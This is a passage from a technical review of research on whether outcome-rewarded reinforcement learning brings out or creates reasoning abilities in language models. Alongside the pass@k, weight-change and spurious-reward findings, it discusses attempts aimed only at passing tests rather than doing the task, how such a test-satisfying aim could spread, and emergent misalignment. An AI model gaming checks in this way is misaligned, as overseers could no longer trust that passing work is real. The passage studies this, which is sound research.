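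There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter language model judged each one several times. Results were reported under three rules, which required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. When solutions were judged this way, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, whose problems the base model could solve with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model did not improve on the base model.

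Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, and the curves on the other 18 looked much the same. Among the hardest of those 18, they found sound working from the base model for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and from the trained model for four of six.

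These samples are too small to settle the question for AIME, and the two groups tested different models on it. Wen and colleagues also required complete working. A base model that skips steps fails that standard even if it has learned the method, and a judge distilled from a reasoning model may give higher ratings to solutions that spell out every step. Their objection is strongest on AIME, where answers are short enough to guess. It is much weaker for coding, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests, yet the curves crossed there too.

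Their theoretical argument doesn't require any new reasoning to appear. Let α be the chance that sound working leads to a right answer, and β the chance that unsound working does. If p is the share of attempts with sound working and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantage in a large group approaches

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound working, and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound working.

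Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever α is greater than β. The same algebra applies to any trait that correlates with success, and Wen and colleagues substitute "long" for "correct" to explain why responses lengthen during training. It also applies to the grader-directed attempts in the previous section, which passed the tests more often than task-directed ones.

Rewarding correct answers also left much faulty reasoning in place. After 180 steps in Wen and colleagues' repeat of the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but it still reached a substantial fraction of those correct answers through flawed reasoning.

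### How many attempts, and from which models

Critics can also object that the verdict depends on k. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) notes that finite sampling cannot distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with very small probability. If n attempts all fail, a success rate as high as about 3/n remains plausible at the 95% confidence level, which is 1.2% after 256 attempts and 0.02% after 16,384. In reply, Yue and colleagues point out that the base models succeeded within sampling budgets that are practical for researchers, which is what matters for elicitation as this report defines it. It is harder to use repeated sampling to show that a trained model's success was impossible before training.

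Another objection is that the models were fairly small and the training short. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this objection by testing models from longer and more elaborate training runs. These included two versions of ProRL, a small model that Nvidia trained for an unusually long time to widen its coverage. For each problem in mathematics, science, factual knowledge, logic or code, they recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither produced a correct answer. Most tests allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, but one model got 256.

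| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

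Every trained model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in n attempts on average, it will fail all n attempts in a sample about 37% of the time, so testing the same model twice would also show some gains and losses. But chance adds equally to gains and losses on average, so it cannot explain the difference between 175 losses and 48 gains.

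The losses are small compared with the number of problems that both models solved, and training could still make a large practical difference on those problems. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

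The two 14-billion-parameter models lost the fewest problems, but they came from different training recipes, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. ProRL's starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so some of its ability to solve problems did not come from pretraining. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models, and Yue and colleagues explicitly left open whether more training at larger scale would let the trained model overtake the base model. Several groups, including ProRL's developers, report that it can, and a later section examines their evidence.

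The crossing might also be due only to less varied outputs. A model that writes nearly the same solution every time gains little from a hundred more attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy, a measure of randomness, matched the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage.

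The higher temperature in that test may not have restored variety in the model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured entropy over the next token and over the final answers from 32 attempts. In ProRL, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning that the model's wording became less predictable even as its answers became more uniform. A higher temperature adds randomness to individual tokens, but this does not necessarily bring back a line of reasoning that training has made very rare.

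### Why some coverage disappears

Work published in 2026 confirms that the crossing is common and shows more clearly when it happens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two newer models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was again higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But coverage grew on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the starting models rarely solved. The Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. ProRL also kept its lead on BoxNet at the largest number of samples that Wu and colleagues tried.

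Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, traced the losses in coverage to continued practice on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its estimated pass@256 is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can raise the model's accuracy but can hardly add to its coverage, and it changes weights that the model also uses for other problems. In their run, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

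Yue and colleagues' step-by-step figures show the same pattern, with most of the gain early and most of the loss late. A DAPO run that Wu and colleagues followed also shows it. On olympiad problems, the run had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. By step 300, the gains had fallen to 5 and the losses had risen to 61.

Yuan and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. A fall in total coverage therefore does not rule out that the model learned to solve some new problems. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

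Under the standard GRPO rule, such groups would have no effect. Yuan and colleagues instead scored each failure as −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so the update made the wrong attempts less likely and left more probability for other outputs. The model could then reach a correct solution without first being rewarded for one. This doesn't show that the base model was practically unable to produce the solution, because 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 1%, and ordinary training draws many more than 256 samples.

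The problems lost from coverage should mainly be those the base model rarely solves. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reports that coverage at 256 attempts fell by 39 points on problems with a low but usable success rate, but only from 69.1% to 68.3% on the full test set. Penalising drift from the base model only on the problems at risk of being lost prevented the loss. The explanation is plausible because most groups of eight attempts at such problems contain no success, but the numbers need independent confirmation. Zhou's appendix gives 201 lost problems overall but 654 in the rare-success group alone, which is hard to reconcile. The main test averages also match, to the first decimal, those that Yue and colleagues published for a much shorter run.

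These results make it hard to defend a general rule that RLVR stays within the base model's limits. Qu suggests first asking what the starting model can already do. If it already samples whole solutions, training should mainly raise scores at small k. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, success at large k may rise too, provided training samples a complete solution at least once. If it lacks a component skill, outcome rewards alone will probably do little. For most of the benchmark problems in these studies, the starting model already samples whole solutions, which helps explain why the results mostly show amplification.

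Cheng and colleagues also sampled 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method absent from the base model's 16 responses to that question. On one coding question, all of the base model's responses compared pairs of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search.

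Sixteen samples are too few to rule out that the base model already uses binary search. A method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them, and binary search is a standard technique that appears many times in the data of any model trained on code. Training changed which method the model used for a question, but the comparison does not show that training produced a new method.

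### Better answers without training

Sampling can raise a base model's scores without further training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to sharpen that distribution directly. Their target distribution raises the base model's probability for each complete response to the fourth power and rescales the results, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

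Lowering the temperature applies a similar operation to one token at a time, with different results. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has probability 0.44 and one possible continuation, or B, which has probability 0.56 and two possible continuations, giving two complete responses with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the probabilities of A and B and rescaling them raises B to 62%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses and rescaling them instead raises A to 55%, because A leads to the single most likely response.

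No program can list every response, so Karan and Du's method approximates the target, without using an answer key. It writes part of a response, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule based on the base model's probabilities, and repeats the process.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 competition problems, ordinary sampling scored 49.6%, low temperature 69.0%, the new method 74.8% and GRPO 78.5%. Lowering the temperature produced about two thirds as large a gain as GRPO training, and the new method nearly nine tenths. On coding problems, which the GRPO training had not included, the new method scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%. The new method's coverage at large k matched the base model's, but it used roughly 8.8 times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling.

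This supports elicitation on these benchmarks more directly than pass@k does, because the base model produced better single answers without anyone selecting the correct ones. The sharpening explanation is less certain. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that this family of samplers does not converge to the intended distribution and in practice searches for likely responses. A more faithful approximation gave only modest gains that varied between models, and choosing the best of several ordinary samples did as well or better. The base model has the ability in either case, but likelihood alone may not explain how these samplers find its good answers.

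The method also differs from outcome-based training in that it favours responses that are likely under the base model, whereas training favours responses that pass. The two could therefore favour different behaviour where a dishonest or careless attempt can pass, even though their scores on mathematics are similar.

### Which habits become dominant

Most of these studies used base models whose pretraining data is secret, so nobody could trace a surviving habit to its source. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this by pretraining small models on known mixtures. Each mixture contained solved mathematics problems in distinctive styles. The solutions were short programs in the TinyGSM dataset, code in another format in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose in OpenMathInstruct2. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on school word problems and tracked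 how often each style appeared.

A 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three styles was writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM style before the end of its first pass through the training problems. That shift accounted for the largest rise in accuracy. The model's pass@64 later declined slightly.

The style a model converged on was usually the most accurate one, but not always the most common one at the start. In one model, 62% of the initial answers used the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% the TinyGSM style, yet the model converged on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy. A larger, one-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three collections came to answer mostly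 in prose, although prose had been its rarest style at the start.

A base model's initial mixture is therefore a poor predictor of what training will make dominant. The second case also differs from the ideal update in the previous section, which would have given more weight to the style that succeeded more often. Even habits that didn't affect correctness became uniform. One model had used both single and double quotation marks around the comments in its programs, but came to use only one kind during training.

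A stronger penalty for diverging from the base model preserved some variety. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model still gave some prose answers, its single-attempt accuracy was similar, and its pass@64 held steady. Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 gave about the same pass@1 as training without a penalty, but a much lower pass@128. Developers therefore can't assume that every KL penalty will preserve minority behaviours.

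### Reach and motive

The overlap between base and trained models suggests that training works with material the base model already had. If a trained model solves a problem by a method its base model already used, it probably still relies on what it learned from human text. That gives some support to the idea that its aims also come from pretraining, but it is no evidence that the base model's whole mix of tendencies survives. The narrowing suggests that some tendencies are lost. In Zhao and colleagues' models, whole styles almost vanished within one pass through the data. An aim that appears in one attempt in a hundred could vanish too if attempts with other aims earn more reward.

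Pass@k might not reflect the loss. Suppose a base model stops once in fifty attempts to point out that the tests contradict the instructions, and the verifier scores that attempt as a failure. Training could remove this habit entirely while pass@1 and pass@256 both rise, because pass@k counts only attempts that pass.

Pass@k also counts all passing attempts alike. In the previous section's example, 6% of the base model's attempts were honest successes and 2% were successes aimed only at the tests, so its pass@32 is about 93%. A model would have the same pass@32 if 8% of its attempts passed and all of those were aimed only at the tests.

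In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model of training, a preference for one method also spreads from the training problems to new problems that resemble them, even if the method does not suit the new problems. They use this to explain why mathematics training can damage performance on other tasks. A tendency to satisfy whatever check is in place might spread in the same way, but their experiments classified solution methods and did not measure aims. Detecting such a tendency would require changing what the check rewards, or removing the check, and seeing whether the language model still does the intended task.

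## How much of the network the training changes

Comparing a model's weights before and after training gives evidence that doesn't depend on how many attempts an evaluator samples. If outcome-based training leaves most of the weights unchanged, the trained model probably still relies on what it learned in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models and found that reinforcement learning had changed only about 5% to 30% of them.

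### Counting the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the published weights of models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

Six of the ten models in the main comparison were trained on preferences between answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) or similar methods. DPO makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely, without a verifier. In the two GRPO models, training left 68.5% of the weights unchanged in DeepSeekMath and 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps.

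The count can depend heavily on the tolerance. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered it to 0.00000001, the unchanged share of a mathematics model trained with PPO fell from 80.8% to 52.5%, although the figure for DeepSeekMath hardly moved. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule, counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored values before and after training were identical. Under this rule, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged in models trained with verifiable rewards. The lowest figures came from the two versions of ProRL, the unusually long training run from the previous section, which changed more than 60% of the weights. The 5% to 30% range therefore does not hold for all outcome-based training.

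The starting model evidently influences which weights change in training. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Even when the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was more than twice that expected by chance.

They also tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a full run, returned to the starting model and repeated the training with all other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also estimates rewards for intermediate steps. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run.

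The two runs also ended with nearly the same weights. At the original tolerance, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all of them matched at a tolerance of 0.0001. The last figure is weaker evidence because, at the learning rate used, a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. Many weights would therefore match at that tolerance regardless of which ones were frozen. Identifying the subnetwork also requires a finished run, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have picked out those weights in advance.

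### Sparse changes can have full rank

An update is sparse if it leaves most entries of a weight matrix unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were sparse but had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Two possible changes to a 3 × 3 weight matrix illustrate the difference:

```
  Change A              Change B
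0.1   0    0          0.1  0.1  0.1
 0   0.1   0          0.1  0.1  0.1
 0    0   0.1         0.1  0.1  0.1
```

Change A alters only three of the nine entries but has rank 3, because different inputs can shift the output in any direction. Change B alters every entry, but it always shifts the three outputs equally, so its rank is 1.

A training update with nearly full rank is not confined to a few directions, but it can still change very few of a matrix's entries. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing 4,096 of the roughly 16.8 million entries, or 0.02%, can be enough for full rank. Rank also doesn't measure how large the changes are. An update with one large component and tiny ones in every other direction has full rank, even if the large component accounts for almost all of its effect.

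### Why so few weights appear to change

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. In outcome-based training, the model learns from its own attempts, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so its weights may need to change less. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty and gradient clipping together made almost no difference. A GRPO run left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with them and 68.8% without them.

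Rounding is part of the explanation. Training programs usually keep a precise 32-bit copy of each weight and round it to a 16-bit format, bfloat16, to run the model. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size leaves the rounded value the same. For a weight of 0.016, the cutoff is about 0.00006. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step moves the weight by about that amount, so it would take around 20 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit copy.

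Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, so training was pushing them to change, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that an update can change nearly all the weights in 32 bits while leaving about 99% of them unchanged in 16 bits. Zhu and colleagues report that Shenfeld and colleagues found that most of this sparsity disappeared when they stored the weights in 32 bits.

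| Measurement | Weights compared | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, tolerance of 0.00001 | Before and after training | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, identical 16-bit values | Before and after training | 36% to 92% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky, identical 16-bit values | One step and the next | About 99% |

Developers also tend to use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, because higher rates can make reinforcement learning unstable. These smaller steps may explain some of the contrast between the two kinds of training. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

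Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding only reveals an underlying pattern in the weight changes. A weight matrix can be broken down into independent directions of different strengths. Pretraining gives the strongest, called the principal directions, a large influence on the model's output. In their theory, reinforcement learning makes small changes to the policy, and the structure of the pretrained network steers those changes away from the principal directions. In the models they examined, reinforcement learning barely rotated these directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them considerably more.

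One test of the theory rotated or rearranged parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in another run fell to chance level, but it stayed high in the other layers. This supports the claim that the pretrained network determines where updates appear. However, the test does not cleanly separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding, because it also changes which positions hold small weights, and a small weight needs a smaller update to change after rounding.

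Weight changes too small to show up after rounding to 16 bits can also have a large combined effect on performance. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, gave a model 64 logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. A single update raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the model ran on its 32-bit weights, while the rounded copy stayed at 19% for three updates. After longer training, however, the 32-bit copy could score 12 to 50 points below the rounded one. One update could hardly have taught the model to solve logic puzzles, so the jump to 84% probably reflects an ability it already had.

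### Training thirteen numbers

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, a very small update might be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies them. Each number set the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes, and many layers shared the same numbers. With only 13 numbers (26 bytes) trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on the GSM8K school word problems with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning.

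The size of the GSM8K gain is unclear because the paper's text gives the untrained model a score of 76%, while a table gives 88.2%. The harder benchmarks are more informative. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with an adapter of 13 trained parameters, and to 55.2% when training could change all 7.6 billion of the model's parameters. The adapter thus produced a gain about two thirds as large as full training did.

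The 26-byte adapter is stronger evidence for elicitation than a count of changed weights. Twenty-six bytes can hold about as much as 26 letters of plain text, far too little to describe new mathematical methods, and the random patterns carry no mathematical knowledge either. The adapter must have been adjusting how the network used abilities it already had. It can still change many of the network's weights, because each of its 13 trained numbers can shift a great many at once.

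Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs so little capacity because a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and features unrelated to success tend to average out over repeated samples. Supervised fine-tuning has no such signal to separate the useful method in a written solution from the incidental details, so the network learns both.

Training more numbers still helped on difficult problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 with 392 trained numbers and 40.0% with full training. Llama models needed more trained numbers than Qwen models to get comparable results, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result for 13 numbers may therefore depend on how well pretraining prepared the model for the test.

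### A linear approximation to the trained model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested whether training had changed how the network processes its input. They replaced each trained model with a linear approximation around its starting model. If z₀(x) is the starting model's list of raw scores for possible next tokens, θ₀ its weights and θ the trained weights, the approximation is

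z(x) ≈ z₀(x) + ∇z₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇z₀(x) measures how much the scores change when each weight of the starting model changes slightly. The approximation multiplies each of these rates by the actual change in that weight and adds up the results, ignoring interactions between the changes. It will be accurate if training mainly changes how the model uses existing features, and poor if training builds new features that depend on many weights changing together.

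The KL divergence between the trained model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with GRPO or DAPO, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models after supervised fine-tuning. The models' internal representations also changed much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. These results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to reach a policy close to its starting point, and so to forget less than supervised fine-tuning.

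Even a divergence of 0.06 per token would add up to about 60 over 1,000 tokens, so the linear approximation could give whole solutions very different probabilities from the trained model's. The approximation also became less accurate as training continued. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on hard problems for up to 2,048 steps, it became less accurate over the same period in which the model solved more problems that the starting model could not, but lost the ability to solve some easier ones. The linear approximation is thus best supported for training that improves abilities the model already has, and may not apply to long runs that produce new ones.

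A smaller experiment by the same group links this behaviour to pretraining. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. The more uneven the original data, the fewer weights changed during reinforcement learning and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Pretrained networks often lost coverage during GRPO, while those that started from random weights did not.

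### Heads and features that appear during training

Studies of models' internal components have found changes that look more like the formation of new mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It estimated which heads contributed most to a model's reasoning and labelled a head emergent if it was in this group after training but not before. Supervised fine-tuning produced many emergent heads, most of which stayed in the group. GRPO produced fewer, and heads entered and left the group as the reward rose and fell.

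The heads existed before training, so "emergent" means that an existing component became more important. Park and colleagues took heads identified in an early GRPO checkpoint and amplified them by 30% in the starting model. The model's score on one mathematics test rose from 56% to 60% and its scores on two others fell, so the heads already affected its mathematical performance. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways.

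Disabling the emergent attention heads gave mixed results. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, it lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. These experiments do not show that the models needed the emergent heads to reason.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training built new reasoning behaviours that the base model lacked. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The study tracked 24,576 features in one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during 58 steps of GRPO. Thirteen of them had a score near zero at the early checkpoints and a clearly positive one by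 the end. One responded to the phrase "The final answer is", another to "we can write", and another to the opening words of a step-by-step plan.

A feature's absence from an early checkpoint is not enough to show that reinforcement learning created it. The autoencoder was trained on the final model, so its features are the ones most useful for describing that model. An earlier checkpoint might perform the same operation using a slightly different combination of internal values, which this autoencoder could miss. The published checkpoints also begin after two training steps and do not include the base model.

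The score measures how much more a feature responds to a chosen list of reasoning words than to other text, not whether the feature is present. An active feature that responds equally to both scores about zero. If the score is computed on each checkpoint's own solutions, a feature that responds to "we can write" will also score low until the model starts using that phrase. The base model's pretraining data included a large amount of mathematical text, which almost certainly contained these stock phrases many times.

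A better test would give the base model and the trained model the same passages, including the relevant phrases, and use an autoencoder trained on both. If a feature were active in the base model, training would have made an existing feature more common. If it were not, researchers could add the feature's pattern to the base model's internal state and see whether the behaviour appeared. They would also need to sample the base model many times. Until then, the 13 features are better evidence that training changed how the model writes its solutions than that it created new reasoning mechanisms.

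### Small updates and large changes in conduct

The weight comparisons generally support the view that training brings out existing abilities, at least for short training on familiar mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about goals, because a small change in weights can produce a large change in behavior. If a model gives refusal a raw score of 2 and compliance a raw score of 1, it refuses about 73% of the time. An update that swaps the two scores makes it comply about 73% of the time, and a linear approximation could describe that update perfectly.

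In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can behave very differently across many situations even when nearly all of its weights stay the same. They fine-tuned chat models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and the models then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A single rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix by the product of two lists of numbers, was enough to cause this. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their result does not show that outcome rewards have the same effect.

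Outcome-based training can also spread an unwelcome habit from very little data. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a model trained on a single geometry problem that it had occasionally answered correctly without any working. The verifier rewarded those bare answers, and after 58 steps the model had largely stopped showing its reasoning. Its average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on 500 other problems had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%.

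The 13-number experiment illustrates the same point. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and picking one character out of a million takes only about 20 bits. If pretraining gave the model many characters with different aims, a tiny update could in principle change which of them usually controls its behaviour, without removing the others or teaching the model a new one.

A model's knowledge of geography, its grammar and its many minor habits rarely affect whether it solves a mathematics problem, so the reward puts little direct pressure on them, and small updates are good reason to expect most of them to remain. But the aim that guides the model during a rewarded task affects every attempt, so the reward acts on it directly. The fraction of weights left unchanged is little evidence about whether that aim has changed.

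## Why random and wrong rewards can raise scores

Researchers can also test how much a model already knew by using a reward that carries no information about which answers are correct. If a model gets better at mathematics when a coin flip decides which attempts to reinforce, it cannot have learned any mathematics from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards* and found large gains in one family of models.

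"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" used GRPO, without a KL penalty, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The training runs differed mainly in the rule for giving an attempt a reward of 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | An attempt scores 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
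|---|---|---|
| True answer | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer is the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

These figures come from the first version of the paper. Shao and colleagues again report the gains for true and random rewards in their February 2026 revision.

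The probability of a random reward affected how quickly the model improved but had little effect on its final score. Rewarding attempts with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a reward. With no rewards, the model did not change.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B made significant gains only with true answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only with informative rewards. Random and wrong rewards mostly left these models' scores unchanged or lowered them. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from them on AIME 2025, a contest written after all the models in the study had been released. Rewards other than the true answer changed its score on that contest by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The contest has only 30 questions, so a difference of less than about two points means little.

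### How a coin flip can change a model

It might seem that random rewards work because most of the rewarded attempts happen to be correct. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if most of the rewarded attempts are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. A random advantage A is independent of the attempt, so its average effect on the weights is

average of (A × gradient) = (average of A) × (average gradient) = 0.

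Individual updates still move the model, but without a preferred direction. Shao and colleagues suggest that the direction comes from clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherited from PPO. Their program generated 1,024 attempts at a time and used them for eight successive updates. After the first of these, the model being trained was no longer quite the model that had written the attempts. For each token, the program computes the ratio R of its new probability to its old one. Once R leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, clipping blocks any push that would move it further out. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average, which gives the following pattern:

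| Ratio R | Push from rewarded attempts | Push from penalised attempts | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | Blocked | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | Blocked | Down | Down |

The same rule applies to every token, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token had an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. The rule therefore raises the token's probability if it falls below 0.68 but never lowers it after a rise. For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the rule lowers the probability as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many updates, likely tokens can gain probability while unlikely ones stay rare.

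It is less clear how clipping would strengthen a whole habit. Only tokens with a probability above about 0.83 are unaffected by the upper limit, and a model that writes code in 65% of its answers may not be that certain when it chooses between code and prose. Still, Shao and colleagues found that average token probability and the use of code both rose with clipping. When they removed clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve scores, although a few runs reached high scores by chance. Two of their three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those comparisons are weaker.

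Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also trace the effect to the algorithm. Random rewards left performance flat with simpler methods such as RLOO, but could raise or lower it considerably with PPO and GRPO. They then tested the algorithms on a bandit problem, a simple choice between options that involves no language model. GRPO, unlike REINFORCE, drifted towards the options it was more likely to choose at the start.

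Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and found that scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this ratio, because the unclipped part is random and tends to cancel out over time, while even a small consistent bias adds up. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise in each update would equal the accumulated noise after about 300 updates.

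As an alternative to the clipping explanation, Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If c of the G attempts in a group are correct, a true reward gives the correct attempts a total advantage of c(G − c)/G (before division by the standard deviation). With random rewards, the correct attempts lose all of that advantage on average. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But even when the loss is smaller, random rewards give correct attempts no net advantage on average. The formula can explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

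### Solving problems in code

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of answering with Python programs, which it could not run. It wrote them in 65% of its answers before reinforcement learning. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, supplied the output itself as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13.

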